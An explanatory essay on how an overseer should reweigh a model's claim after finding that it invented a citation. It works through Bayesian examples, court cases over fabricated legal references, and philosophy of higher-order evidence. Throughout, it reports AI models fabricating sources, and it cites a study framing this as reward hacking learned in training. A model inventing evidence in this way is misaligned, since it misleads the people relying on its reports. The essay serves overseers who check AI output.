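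In all three rows of the table, discovering the fabrication cuts the citation's ratio from 5 to 1. This is the undercutting, and it lowers confidence from 95 to 80 per cent. Confidence falls below 80 per cent only if the fabrication is also evidence against the claim itself. In the first row it is not, so confidence stays at 80 per cent. In the second row it is, but the claim is still more likely true than false. Pollock defined a rebutting defeater as a reason to deny the claim, and the second row's ratio of one half is hardly such a reason by itself. In the third row, the evidence against the claim outweighs the model's say-so, leaving the overseer less confident than before consulting the model.

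Confidence falls below its starting point only when the ratio for the fabrication is smaller than 1 divided by the ratio for the say-so. In the example, the ratio for the fabrication must be below a quarter, which is quite hard to meet. The condition is much easier to meet when the model's say-so is weak evidence. If the say-so has a ratio of only 1.5, the rates in the middle row lower the overseer's confidence from 50 per cent to 43.

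A real audit that the model had misreported would be direct evidence about the software, whereas an invented audit can count against the claim only through what the overseer knows about the model's habits. If the overseer reads the real audit and finds that the auditors tested the software and found no fault, the likelihood ratio might be about one fifth. Odds of 4 to 1 would then fall to 0.8 to 1, a probability of 44 per cent.

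### Absence of evidence

The third row is based on the assumption that true claims of this kind nearly always have a real source to cite. An invented audit therefore suggests that no real audit exists, which in turn suggests that there is no fault to find.

People often object that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. As a rule of probability this is wrong. If finding a real audit that reported the fault would raise the overseer's confidence, then learning that there isn't one must lower it, at least slightly. With E for the existence of such an audit, the ratio for its absence is

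[1 − P(E | H)] / [1 − P(E | not-H)]

If auditors would report 90 per cent of real faults and 20 per cent of imaginary ones, finding no report is one eighth as likely when the fault is real as when it is imaginary (10/80). If hardly anyone audits such software, and the figures are 10 per cent and 2 per cent, the ratio is 90/98, or about 0.92. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is decent advice in the second case, where the missing report changes the odds too little to matter.

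In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that missing evidence counts against a claim when researchers strongly expected to find it. Scientists who study the distant past appeal to missing evidence although they seldom expect to find much. Brewer argues instead that these appeals are justified because they help researchers investigate the auxiliary hypotheses around a claim. The objection has less force against the formula above, which sets no threshold and gives little weight to the absence of weakly expected evidence. But Brewer's proposal suits an overseer fairly well. An auxiliary hypothesis here might be that the department publishes its audits, which someone can check with a phone call.

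A fabricated source is less direct evidence against a claim than confirmation that no real source exists, because a model can invent an audit even when there is a real one. A fabrication is therefore strong evidence against a claim only if true claims usually leave sources behind and the model would usually have found them. The next table shows how the final confidence depends on both conditions, assuming that the model invents a source half the time when there is no real one and that its assertion still has a ratio of 4.

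| | Real sources exist for 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones | Real sources exist for 10% of true claims and 2% of false ones |
|---|---|---|
| The model never invents when a real source exists | 33% | 79% |
| The model invents 40% of the time even when a real source exists | 77% | 80% |

Only one cell is alarming. In the other three, the overseer loses the support of the citation and almost nothing else.

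### Evidence on how the two rates differ

No experiment described here measures the ratio for the fabrication directly, but several provide indirect evidence about it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve open models on 900 questions about US federal case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had a well-known source, a third had an obscure one, and a third had none. The models came from different stages of training, from the raw model to the finished assistant. Fabrication rose steeply with training, more or less together in all three groups. The estimated rate rose from 5 to 57 per cent where an obscure source existed, and somewhat more slowly where no source existed, possibly because it had less room to rise.

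The rise wasn't concentrated in the questions without a source, as it should have been if models invented sources only when they had nothing to cite. An invented reference is therefore weaker evidence that no real one exists. The study doesn't establish the ratio, however, because its groups differ in whether a source exists, not in whether a claim is true. Its models are also well behind current commercial ones.

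The wording of the prompt also affects how often models fabricate citations. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the share of responses from trained models with a fabricated one rose from 34 to 74 per cent. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45 per cent. A high rate limits how much a fabrication should lower confidence in the conclusion. If a model invents sources for 74 per cent of its true claims, then even if it also invents them for all its false ones, the ratio of the two rates is 0.74, and confidence in the worked example falls only to 75 per cent.

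The same limit makes the differences between models important. The worst model tested by Topaz and colleagues gave invented references in 98.4 per cent of its responses, so one more invention from it is almost no evidence about a particular claim. The best model's rate was 10.2 per cent, so the ratio could be much lower. The 5 per cent in the third row is also realistic for models with web search, which invented 3 to 13 per cent of their links in tests by Rao and colleagues.

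Some evidence suggests that the ratio is below 1. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) gave 18 models questions with known answers, each with about 20 documents, and asked them to cite the documents that supported the answer. Most models cited better when they answered correctly. On questions that require linking two to four facts, GPT-5.2 answered 69 per cent correctly. It failed to cite 20 per cent of the necessary documents overall and 13 per cent when its answer was right, which implies about 35 per cent when it was wrong.

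If fabrication followed the same pattern, the ratio would be a little under 0.4, and confidence in the example would fall to about 60 per cent. That assumption is very uncertain. The models were choosing among documents they had been given, so their failures were mostly omissions, and a model may omit a document for different reasons than it invents one. On one of the other question sets, a few models' citations were slightly worse when their answers were right.

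How much has been written about a topic also matters. According to Naser, earlier researchers found that GPT-4o invented 28 to 29 per cent of its references on less visible conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder, but 6 per cent on major depression. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* suggests that this is because thinly researched topics are scarce in the training text and often have few good public sources. An invented reference on an obscure disorder may therefore reflect only how little has been written about it, whereas one on major depression is more surprising and should lower confidence more.

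For a chatbot that answers from memory, a ratio between about one half and 1 seems a reasonable working assumption, which puts confidence in the example's conclusion between 67 and 80 per cent. An overseer should have specific reasons for using a ratio near one eighth, such as a log showing that a capable search agent looked in the right places and found nothing.

Measuring the rates is better than assuming them. The overseer can ask the model 100 questions with known answers, request a source each time, and count the invented sources separately for right and wrong answers. The model should have the same search tools and the same kind of prompt as in the original work. If 15 of 75 right answers and 10 of 25 wrong ones come with an invented source, the measured rates are 20 and 40 per cent. But 25 wrong answers is a small sample, and a true rate from under 25 to nearly 60 per cent could easily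 produce the second figure.

### Faint praise

People make a similar inference when they read letters of reference. If a maths teacher recommends James for a mathematics degree and writes only that he is punctual, most readers will think less of James, even though punctuality is a good thing. This seems to conflict with Bayes' rule, because evidence in favour of a claim should never lower its probability.

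Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, explain it as an inference from what the teacher left out. Their model has three possible reports about James's mathematical ability: the teacher can state that he is good at maths (e), state that he isn't (¬e), or say nothing (n). If h is the claim that James is good at maths, silence lowers confidence whenever

P(n | h) < P(n | ¬h)

This holds for a teacher who knows James's work, wants him to succeed and won't lie, but not for a tutor who meets James once a term and knows nothing about his maths, because the tutor would be silent either way.

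The researchers tested this on 95 students, who read that James was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". Students who thought the words came from his maths teacher became less willing to admit him, while those who thought they came from the tutor showed no reliable change. When the teacher praised James's mathematical ability before adding the remark about punctuality, the remark slightly helped him.

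The students also estimated how likely the referee would be to say each thing. Of the 62 who read only the weak remark, all but four gave figures that predict a fall in their ratings, and the ratings of those four didn't fall. But the 62 included the tutor group, whose ratings didn't reliably drop even though most of its members gave figures that predict some fall. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.43, which is respectable for a model with no adjustable parameters but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013) keep the same explanation in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, an inference from critical missing evidence.

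An agent with good search tools and instructions to support its conclusion is in roughly the teacher's position. If a damning audit existed, the agent would probably have cited it, so an invented audit is a bad sign for the claim. A chatbot writing from memory is more like the tutor. The comparison isn't perfect, because the teacher chooses to leave information out but doesn't invent any, while a model that fabricates evidence breaks the condition of giving only true information. The arithmetic still requires only the probability that a real source would have appeared. Readers of reference letters can judge that probability from long experience of teachers, but an overseer has to estimate it from logs and tests.

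### The fallacy of rejecting a claim because an argument for it is bad

Concluding that a claim is false because somebody argued for it badly is a well-known mistake, sometimes called the argument from fallacy. People often make bad arguments for true claims. An overseer whose confidence has just dropped from 95 to 33 per cent because of a footnote might reasonably worry that they have made this mistake.

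The formula can be checked against an established claim. Suppose a model asserts that smoking causes lung cancer and invents a study to prove it. The claim remains very likely under the formula, which starts from the other evidence, whereas someone who commits the fallacy would begin to doubt that smoking is dangerous. If the other evidence makes the odds 999 to 1, even the harshest row of the table gives 999 × 4 × 1/8, or about 500 to 1, so the claim is still 99.8 per cent likely. One eighth is also far too harsh here, because an invented study doesn't suggest that real ones are missing when many are known to exist.

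Another check is to imagine that the model invents an audit in one session to support its claim that the software is faulty, and a different audit in another session to support the claim that it is sound. If an invented audit showed that a claim was false, the software would be neither faulty nor sound, which is impossible. Under the formula, the two discoveries of fabrication cancel if the model treats both claims alike, and the overseer returns to even odds.

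So the overseer needs a reason beyond the fabricated citation to lower confidence below what the AI's assertion alone would support. In the third row, the reason is that if a claim of this kind were true, it would have real sources and the model would have found them. Without a reason like that, confidence should be 80 per cent, and going lower would be the fallacy.

The opposite mistake is to keep the old confidence because nobody has shown the claim to be false. Deloitte's assurance that its corrections left the findings unaffected encourages this mistake. Readers who had relied on the invented sources no longer had a reason for the confidence those sources gave them, even if every finding was correct. But many readers also had other evidence, such as the ombudsman's finding that hundreds of cancellations of income support were unlawful. Suppose a reader of that finding was already 90 per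 cent sure that the scheme had serious defects, and gave no weight to Deloitte's word. If the fabrication halved the odds, this reader would still be 82 per cent sure.

### Several citations

Usually some of the citations are real. Suppose the model cites three audits, and the overseer finds that two are real and support the claim but the third is invented. If the starting odds are 4 to 1, each real audit has a likelihood ratio of 5, and the invented one has a ratio of one half, the odds become 4 × 5 × 5 × 1/2, or 50 to 1, which is 98 per cent. Without the invented audit they would have been 100 to 1, or 99 per cent. Even this small reduction may be too large. An invented citation counts against a claim when it suggests that strong evidence is missing, but here the overseer already has strong evidence from the two real audits.

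Multiplying like this is legitimate only if each ratio takes account of the evidence already counted. Two newspaper articles about the same audit are one piece of evidence, because the second would have appeared whether or not the auditors were right. Counting them once gives odds of 4 × 5, or 20 to 1, and confidence of 95 per cent instead of 99. In McGrath's examples, two newspapers that *independently* contradict a Buzzfeed story can defeat it, while the discovery that Buzzfeed relied on one anonymous source with a personal interest undercuts the story however many reporters worked on it. If a real blog post took its claim from the same chatbot, or from the same invented audit, it loses its value as evidence along with the audit.

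The AI's say-so may also overlap with the surviving sources. A model that has read a real audit and repeats its finding provides no evidence beyond the audit itself, so using both the say-so's ratio of 4 and the audit's ratio of 5 would count the same evidence twice. The overseer should use only the audit's ratio, which gives 83 per cent. The earlier tests for whether an answer depended on a source can help identify these cases.

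Inventions can also share a cause. If a model invents five audits, somebody probably asked for five references, and a model with no real documents to draw on may invent all five as readily as one. The overseer then learns from the first invention that the model had no documents, which at a ratio of one half lowers confidence from 80 to 67 per cent, and the other four add nothing. Treating the five as independent would give a combined ratio of 1/32 and lower confidence to 11 per cent, which is almost certainly too low. The right figure will often lie between the two, but much nearer 67 per cent when the inventions come from a single answer.

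The number of surviving citations can mislead too. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared research agents built on different companies' models and found that those giving more citations tended to be less accurate. OpenAI's models cited the most, but only 39 to 59 per cent of their cited claims passed a fact check, compared with 77 per cent for the more selective Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison is between vendors, so it doesn't show that a given model becomes less accurate as it cites more. In another of Naboulsi's experiments, a simple classifier scored answers using only surface features of citations, such as how many there were, much as a reader impressed by a long reference list does. It ranked the trained models' answers above the raw models' in 86 per cent of pairs, although the trained models fabricated far more often.

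Real sources are weaker evidence when the model searched only for those supporting one side. In the first worked example, auditors reported a fault in 80 per cent of faulty programs and 20 per cent of sound ones. If the department commissioned two independent audits and both reported a fault, the likelihood ratio is 4 × 4, or 16. But suppose there were ten independent audits, and somebody asked the model for evidence that the software was faulty. At least two of the ten would report a fault 62 per cent of the time if the software were sound, and almost always if it were faulty, so the ratio for being able to produce two such audits is only about 1.6. Both citations would pass a check that they exist and say what the model claims, but the overseer would still need to find out about the other eight audits.

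## Looking for real support and redoing the argument

To find the other eight audits, the overseer has to run a new search, and the same goes for replacing an invented one. The calculations so far only give the overseer a level of confidence to hold in the meantime. If much depends on the conclusion, somebody should find out whether anything real supports it, which takes roughly five steps:

1. State the claim in one sentence without its citation, and split the sentence if it makes more than one claim.
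2. Write down what would count for the claim and what would count against it.
3. Look for both kinds of evidence, somewhere other than in the model that invented the source, and keep a record of searches that find nothing.
4. Read whatever turns up, and check where each source got its information.
5. Rebuild the argument from those sources alone, and state the conclusion no more strongly than they allow.

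The evidence can come from a test instead of a publication. An overseer who wants to know whether the welfare software wrongly suspends payments could run it on 50 invented claimants who have met all their obligations. This would be more informative than most audits.

### Rechecking the "body literacy" studies

A US case from August 2026 shows why it helps to separate the claims first. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy. By law, about three quarters of the grant money goes to repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest pays for testing new ideas. In June 2026 HHS invited applications under new rules that required every programme to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS described as understanding how the body functions in a state of health. Two counties and two non-profit organisations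 sued.

In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that the studies HHS cited on body literacy "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" attached to them. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, had looked up all seven studies and could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be made up, and the other three had not appeared in the journals HHS named but had titles similar to those of real articles in other journals.

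A wrong journal name can be a clerical error, so those three might have been sound sources with bad references. The plaintiffs read the real articles, and their brief, published by Public Citizen (2026), describes two of them. One analysed rates of sexually transmitted infection among adults with several partners, although HHS had cited it on "adolescent sexual decision-making". The other reviewed how well fertility-awareness methods of family planning work, but HHS had cited it for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent. The plaintiffs argued that the third article didn't support HHS's claim either, but didn't describe it. This is one side's account, and the judge did not read the articles himself. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), nobody challenged the other two citations, though that doesn't mean anybody confirmed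 them.

Cooper called the pattern "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" but did not find that HHS had used AI, so the case is mainly an example of an agency publishing references without looking them up.

With the citations gone, HHS's position comes apart into at least three claims, and they fare differently:

- *Teaching body literacy reduces teenage pregnancy.* HHS itself acknowledged a "near absence" of national standards for teaching it, and the plaintiffs' expert knew of no curriculum that centred on it and met the other new rules. Hardly anybody could have tested the idea, so the lack of studies says little about whether it works. The claim has lost its support but might be true.
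- *Abstinence-only teaching reduces teenage pregnancy.* The same expert stated that it does not, which is evidence against the claim itself. HHS had not answered this evidence when Cooper ruled, and he noted that the record didn't settle whether it holds for particular age groups or communities.
- *Body literacy programmes qualify for the money reserved for proven programmes.* A lack of evidence is enough to sink this claim, because the law asks for proof. Cooper thought the requirement "seemingly irreconcilable" with the statute, though he left the point undecided.

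The first and third claims, "it works" and "it has been shown to work", are easy to confuse. If every citation is lost, the first could still be true, but there is no longer a basis for the third.

An overseer should read the opinion as well as the reports about it. Crosscheck says the judge found that HHS had "built its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist". Cooper's remark about the studies takes up one sentence and one quotation in a 61-page opinion. He thought the policy was probably unlawful mainly because its terms were vague, it ran against the evidence and HHS had not explained why it changed course. Crosscheck's summary could lead a reader to think that he based his decision on the citations. Crosscheck also credits the D.C. Circuit with a sentence about the grants that Cooper quotes from a Ninth Circuit decision, but that error is harmless because the sentence is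 real and means the same whichever court wrote it.

### Asking the model for another source

Asking the model that invented the audit for a better one is the quickest way to replace it, but a request like "find me an audit showing that this software is faulty" specifies the conclusion in advance. An audit that cleared the software wouldn't meet that request, so a model that finds one is likely to leave it out and keep looking, or to invent another audit that reports faults.

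Suppose that the model does come back with a real audit that reports a fault. How much this is worth depends on how many attempts it took. As a made-up example, let each search have a 60 per cent chance of turning up a supporting source if the claim is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false, and treat the searches as independent. The likelihood ratio for finding at least one supporting source in *n* searches is

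[1 − (1 − 0.6)ⁿ] / [1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ]

With one search the ratio is 3, which raises confidence from even odds to 75 per cent. With five searches the ratio is about 1.5, and confidence rises from even odds to 60 per cent. With ten it is 1.1, and confidence rises only to 53 per cent, because ten searches would turn up a supporting source for almost any claim.

The failed searches are evidence too. If four searches found nothing and the fifth found a supporting audit, the ratio for the whole record is

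(0.4⁴ × 0.6) / (0.8⁴ × 0.2) ≈ 0.19

which lowers confidence from 50 per cent to 16. An overseer who sees only the fifth result would become more confident, when the full record should make them much less so. Real searches overlap, so the true effect would be smaller than this, but it explains why the record should include the searches that failed.

If a model's error came from its training, the same error will probably affect how it evaluates new sources. Another company's model may have been trained on much the same text and so may share the error. The overseer can still use the original model to search for sources, provided that the overseer asks a neutral question ("What have tests of this software found?") and, in a separate session, asks for the best evidence that the software is sound, and that a person reads the results.

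People do much the same thing when challenged. ABA Journal's *Appeals court upholds trial order citing fake cases* describes a California dispute over a dog named Kyra, in which a lawyer cited two nonexistent cases to oppose shared custody. When the other side questioned the cases, she at first insisted they were real and produced more fictitious citations to support them. She later admitted she had used AI among other online resources. The original fake cases had appeared in a Reddit article about pet custody.

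The case also shows why the overseer should trace where a source got its information. The opposing side took the two cases from the lawyer's letter and put them in a proposed order, which a court then approved. Anyone searching afterwards could have found a genuine court order that relied on both cases and mistaken it for independent confirmation.

### Replacing the source and leaving the claim alone

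In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, disciplined two immigration lawyers over briefs in an asylum case. The opening brief cited "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", neither of which exists. One of the lawyers then asked to correct these "typographical errors" by replacing the fake cases with two real ones that had similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*.

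The judges read the replacement cases. The brief had cited "Eduardo" for the point that reports on conditions in a country can corroborate an applicant's fear of persecution. The replacement, *Udo*, mentions such reports only once, where it describes those in an earlier case as having "little probative value". The brief had cited "Lay" to show that courts shouldn't discount affidavits from witnesses who cannot attend. The replacement, *Lai*, doesn't mention affidavits, so the lawyer had also asked to change "affidavits" in the brief to "corroboration", but *Lai* didn't support the new wording either.

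The substitution wasn't a complete failure, because *Udo* does state the legal standard for which the brief had cited "Eduardo" elsewhere. That may have been luck. The court inferred that the lawyers had picked the real cases with the closest names to hide where the invented ones came from, and a search for a similar name can find a supporting case only by accident. The change from "affidavits" to "corroboration" also shows that someone adjusted the claim to fit the source.

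The same lawyer filed another correction in a different client's case, again replacing "Eduardo" with *Udo* and calling the original merely an error. Both briefs had cited the invented case with the same volume and page number. Because both came from one firm, the match was not independent evidence that the case existed, though it might have reassured a reader who compared them.

The lawyers eventually conceded that the firm's brief writers, who were not yet licensed, had probably used AI against its rules. No licensed lawyer had read the cases, which was a human failure. The court also warned that citing real cases that don't support the argument may do more harm in the long run than citing invented ones, because the error is harder to notice. It cited a 2024 test in which two specialised legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17 and 33 per cent of queries. Common mistakes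 included misreading a court's decision and presenting an argument the court had rejected as if it were the ruling. Those rates may have fallen since, but an overseer who finds a replacement source with such a tool still has to read it.

Deloitte's replacement references had a similar weakness, according to the scholar who had co-written some of them.

### Deleting the footnote

Some people only delete the bad reference. This removes a falsehood but leaves the sentence it supported unchanged, along with any recommendation that depends on that sentence. The sentence may even look better than before, since readers often take a statement without a footnote for common knowledge or the writer's own finding.

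Deleting the citation also destroys useful information. A reader could have looked up the audit and discovered the problem, but after the deletion the next overseer has no way to know that the claim once cited an invented source. A note such as "we found no audit of this software in three databases or from the department" is better because it shows what the claim lacks and where somebody has already looked.

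In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief and removed both the citations and the arguments that went with them, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). An overseer can sensibly start the same way, by removing any argument whose only support was a fictitious case until somebody finds real support for it. The overseer then has to look for that support, which the court had no duty to do.

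The lawyer in *Smith* admitted that she hadn't checked enough, but denied that anybody had used generative AI to write the passage. The court did not establish where the cases came from, so *Smith* can't count as evidence about models. A database of AI failures included it anyway, though the same entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial.

### What courts decide and what they leave open

Courts often punish invented authorities severely, but a severe ruling doesn't show that the underlying legal claim is wrong. Buckley (2026), in *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*, reports that the court threw out a petition in June 2026 over false citations from AI. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce case before the Nebraska Supreme Court, the husband's lawyer had filed a brief with many nonexistent or inaccurate citations and asked to replace it. The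 court refused, and later struck the brief and dismissed the appeal. Both outcomes show only that the lawyer had not done what courts require.

Other cases went the opposite way. The Ninth Circuit granted the asylum seekers' petition in November 2025 and, seven months later, suspended their lawyers from practising before it for six months. In the dispute over the dog Kyra, the appeals court agreed that the trial court had relied "in material part on fictional cases", but upheld the order because the man who wanted shared custody had submitted the draft containing those cases himself and objected too late. That reason is unrelated to whether sharing the dog was a good idea.

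One of the asylum briefs quoted the decision *Kamalthas* as stating that disbelief of an applicant isn't necessarily a "death knell" for a claim under the Convention Against Torture. Those words actually come from another decision. This made no difference to the Ninth Circuit, because the lawyer's duty was to cite the right case. But it should matter a great deal to somebody who wants to know whether the statement is good law, since the search showed that the quotation was real and only the case name was wrong.

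Cooper applied a similar restriction to HHS. At the hearing, government lawyers said that not every part of a programme had to address abstinence or body literacy. Cooper accepted that this might be sensible but refused to rely on it, because it came from the lawyers and not the agency. Courts may consider only the reasons an agency gave when it decided. An overseer asking whether body literacy works can give full weight to a good study published last week. But if the question is whether HHS decided properly, the court's rule is the right one, because HHS can't have relied on a study it hadn't seen.

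Cooper's ruling is also only preliminary. It stops HHS from applying the new policy while the case continues, because Cooper found that the plaintiffs will probably win. It does not restore the grants HHS had already cancelled. Crosscheck reported on 1 September that the case was still open and nobody had appealed.

### How often a conclusion survives

It would help to know how often an answer with an invented reference is right. Researchers usually grade answers and references separately, but an early medical study comes close to pairing them. In *Learning to Fake It*, Gravel, D'Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu (2023) asked ChatGPT 20 questions taken from published medical articles and requested references. Of the 59 references they checked, 41 did not exist. Researchers who had written the original articles graded 17 of the answers, gave them a median score of 60 per cent and found five major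 and seven minor factual errors.

Even if each major error was in a different answer, 12 of the 17 answers had none. There were too few real references to cover all 12, so several answers without a major error must have included an invented source. The study is small and used ChatGPT as it was in February 2023, so its proportions can't be applied to current models. But it confirms that a sound answer can easily come with a fake reference, at least in medicine.

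The evidence on deep research agents is more scattered. In the tests described earlier, one group of researchers counted invented links and another fact-checked cited claims. The two groups used different questions and systems, so nobody can combine their figures to work out how often an agent is right when one of its links is invented.

The closest measurement of what happens when somebody removes bad evidence and redoes the argument comes from research on retracted medical trials. Chang Xu and colleagues (2025), in the BMJ paper *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, looked for meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, that had included a trial later retracted. They recalculated 3,902 of them without the retracted trials:

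| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the pooled effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

Most results therefore held up fairly well. Some of the changes may also be smaller than they sound, because a very small shift can reverse an effect close to zero or make a borderline result lose its significance. Meta-analyses with few trials were more likely to change.

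Retracted trials are only loosely comparable to invented references. Journals retract trials for many reasons, and some retracted trials involved real patients and partly usable data, whereas an invented audit contains no data. A meta-analysis also usually includes other trials, while a model's claim often has only one footnote. The BMJ figures are therefore more relevant to a report that cites twenty sources for one conclusion, two of them invented, than to a sentence with one fake reference. Even if a meta-analysis's result stays the same without the retracted trials, it may be wrong, because the remaining trials may have faults of their own.

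### Putting the argument back together

The result of the search should replace some of the earlier guesswork. In the middle row of the worked example, the model's claim put the odds that the software was faulty at 4 to 1. Discovering that the audit was invented halved those odds to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. Suppose the overseer now finds a real audit that the model hadn't seen, and that it reports the fault and has a likelihood ratio of 5. Multiplying 2 by 5 gives odds of 10 to 1, or 91 per cent.

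But the odds were halved on the suspicion that there was no real audit to cite, and the overseer now has one. If the model's tendency to invent depends on the truth of the claim only through whether a real audit exists, then

P(F | A, E, H) / P(F | A, E, not-H) = 1

where E is the existence of the real audit and the other letters mean what they did before. The penalty drops out, the odds are 4 × 5, or 20 to 1, and confidence is back at 95 per cent. That is the figure the overseer started with, but this time somebody has read the audit. The assumption is a little generous. Models also invent more when they know little about a question, which makes their say-so worth less, so a figure between 91 and 95 per cent is reasonable.

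Contrary evidence goes into the same calculation. If the overseer finds a later, independent test that found no fault, with a likelihood ratio of one quarter, the odds fall from 20:1 to 5:1, a probability of 83 per cent. The overseer would probably not have found that test by asking only for a replacement footnote.

If a thorough search finds no evidence for or against the conclusion, that result again replaces the penalty for the fabrication. How much it lowers confidence depends on how likely a real fault was to leave a record. A quick search that could easily have missed an audit should lower confidence less.

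The overseer will often find evidence for a narrower claim than the model's original one. A real audit might cover only one type of payment and a version of the software that the department has since replaced. The rebuilt conclusion should be that the old version wrongly suspended that type of payment. The separate claim that the current version does so still has no source.

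## Revising confidence in the reasoning process

Few overseers will rebuild a whole report this way. A long answer about the welfare software might summarise thirty documents, add up the payments affected and draw a dozen smaller inferences. The invented audit doesn't bear directly on the sums or the summaries, but it is higher-order evidence about how well the same model handles evidence, so the overseer has to decide how much of the remaining work to doubt.

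Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, in which people get bad news about their own reasoning.

### Doubting reasoning that was sound

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, describes someone who solves an easy puzzle by reasoning that, since all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then reveal that they drugged the solver's coffee. The drug leaves people feeling normal, but 80 per cent are susceptible to it and almost always get such puzzles wrong. Christensen thinks the solver should become much less confident in the answer, even if the solver is one of the immune 20 per cent and reasoned perfectly.

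If this seems too strict, suppose the answer were the dose of a medicine for a critically ill patient. A doctor who had just learned about the drug shouldn't write the prescription without asking someone else to check the dose. Christensen takes this to show that the doctor's confidence should fall.

The solver might reply, "I can see that my answer is right, and the drug makes people get it wrong, so I must be immune." But a susceptible person could make the same argument, and in Christensen's story the solver has watched videos of people insisting on absurd answers. Christensen concludes that the solver must *bracket* the original reasoning, or set it at least partly aside, when judging whether to trust it. The drawback is that the solver can no longer give full weight to the facts of the puzzle, even though they still guarantee the answer.

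Richard Feldman also thinks such evidence should lower confidence, and he distinguishes it from ordinary undercutting. Pollock's red light casts doubt on whether one object is red, although things that look red usually are. The drug casts doubt on whether the solver's evidence ever supported the answer. Christensen thinks Feldman's contrast misses some cases but agrees that the difference does not justify ignoring the warning.

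Neither philosopher gives a fixed amount by which to lower confidence. Christensen reports that some people would drop to 20 per cent confidence in the puzzle, some would stay certain and others would fall in between. In *Evidentialism, higher-order evidence, and disagreement*, Feldman (2009) argues that there is no true general principle for responding to disagreement beyond believing what the total evidence supports. If that also holds for fabrications, an overseer shouldn't expect to find a rule such as subtracting 20 points for each invented source.

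### Keeping the belief while doubting its basis

Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that this view leads to a contradiction. Suppose a correct rule of reasoning requires Suzy to believe something, and she follows it. She then gets misleading evidence that she made a mistake. The rule still applies, so she ought to keep the belief. But if evidence of a mistake can defeat a belief, another correct rule requires her to give it up, and she can't do both.

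One response is a single master rule that covers every possible situation, but Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that anybody could follow it. Another is to accept that Suzy faces a real dilemma, but then it is hard to explain why giving up the belief is better. The last is to rank the rules. People can get misleading evidence about the ranking too, so this response requires either an endless series of further rankings or some rule that no evidence can defeat. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational even when the believer has strong evidence that it isn't.

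The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot called Aisha who correctly works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is at an altitude where thin air can impair reasoning and pilots get such calculations right only half the time. On the *level-splitting* view, she should stay confident that she has enough fuel while also believing that her evidence may well not support that conclusion. On the *steadfast* view, she should dismiss the warning altogether.

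Level-splitting seems incoherent to many philosophers. Sophie Horowitz objects that if Aisha may keep her belief each time this happens, she may also count each belief as a success. After a few flights she would have an excellent record, from which she could conclude that thin air never affects her. Conee defends the original view more directly in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, arguing that some versions of it escape Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument.

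The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that people who ignore such warnings deserve criticism, because ignoring them is a bad habit for anyone who wants true beliefs. Nobody in this debate recommends flying passengers to Hawaii despite such a warning. They disagree largely about whether someone who did so would be irrational or would have some other fault.

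### From judging oneself to judging a machine

The warning about thin air gives Aisha a reason to doubt her calculation, but it doesn't give one to somebody reading the same dials from the ground. Christensen makes the same point about the puzzle. A sober friend who can see why Ferdinand isn't a bull needn't become less confident of it because the solver drank the coffee.

If an overseer can see the evidence and follow the model's argument, the model's faults give no reason to discount that argument. If the overseer can't, the model's answer is like a reading from an instrument, and the invented audit is ordinary evidence that the instrument is unreliable. In both cases, the invented audit casts doubt on the model's reasoning, not the overseer's. The overseer doesn't have to set aside their own reasoning, so Lasonen-Aarnio's puzzle hardly arises. They can lower their confidence in steps they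 haven't checked without first settling the philosophical debate.

In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) objects that Christensen's conclusion requires a principle on which a person's judgment replaces the evidence behind it, and that this principle is false. The objection is serious in the solver's case, because the solver still has the facts of the puzzle, but much less serious for an overseer who has seen only the model's answer and not the evidence behind it.

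Courts are a closer comparison than drugged puzzle-solvers. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026), in *Higher-order evidence and legal cross-examination*, argue that lawyers question opposing witnesses mainly to produce this kind of doubt. One of their examples is Mark Fuhrman, the detective who found a bloody glove on O. J. Simpson's estate. At Simpson's 1995 trial, Fuhrman denied under oath that he had ever used a racial slur, but the defence had tapes of him using it. Although the tapes had no direct bearing on the glove, De Benedetto and Peruzzi think they gave the jurors stronger reasons to distrust the glove evidence than to accept it.

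The comparison with Fuhrman is imperfect, because the tapes also suggested a motive for planting evidence, and an invented reference usually suggests no motive. An invented audit is more like the testimony of Wílmer Ayola, a witness in a Colombian case over a student's death. Ayola described an assault in detail, and the defence then produced records showing that he had been on duty as a security guard far away that night. If the records are right, his account was not based on anything he saw, just as the invented audit is not based on any auditor's work.

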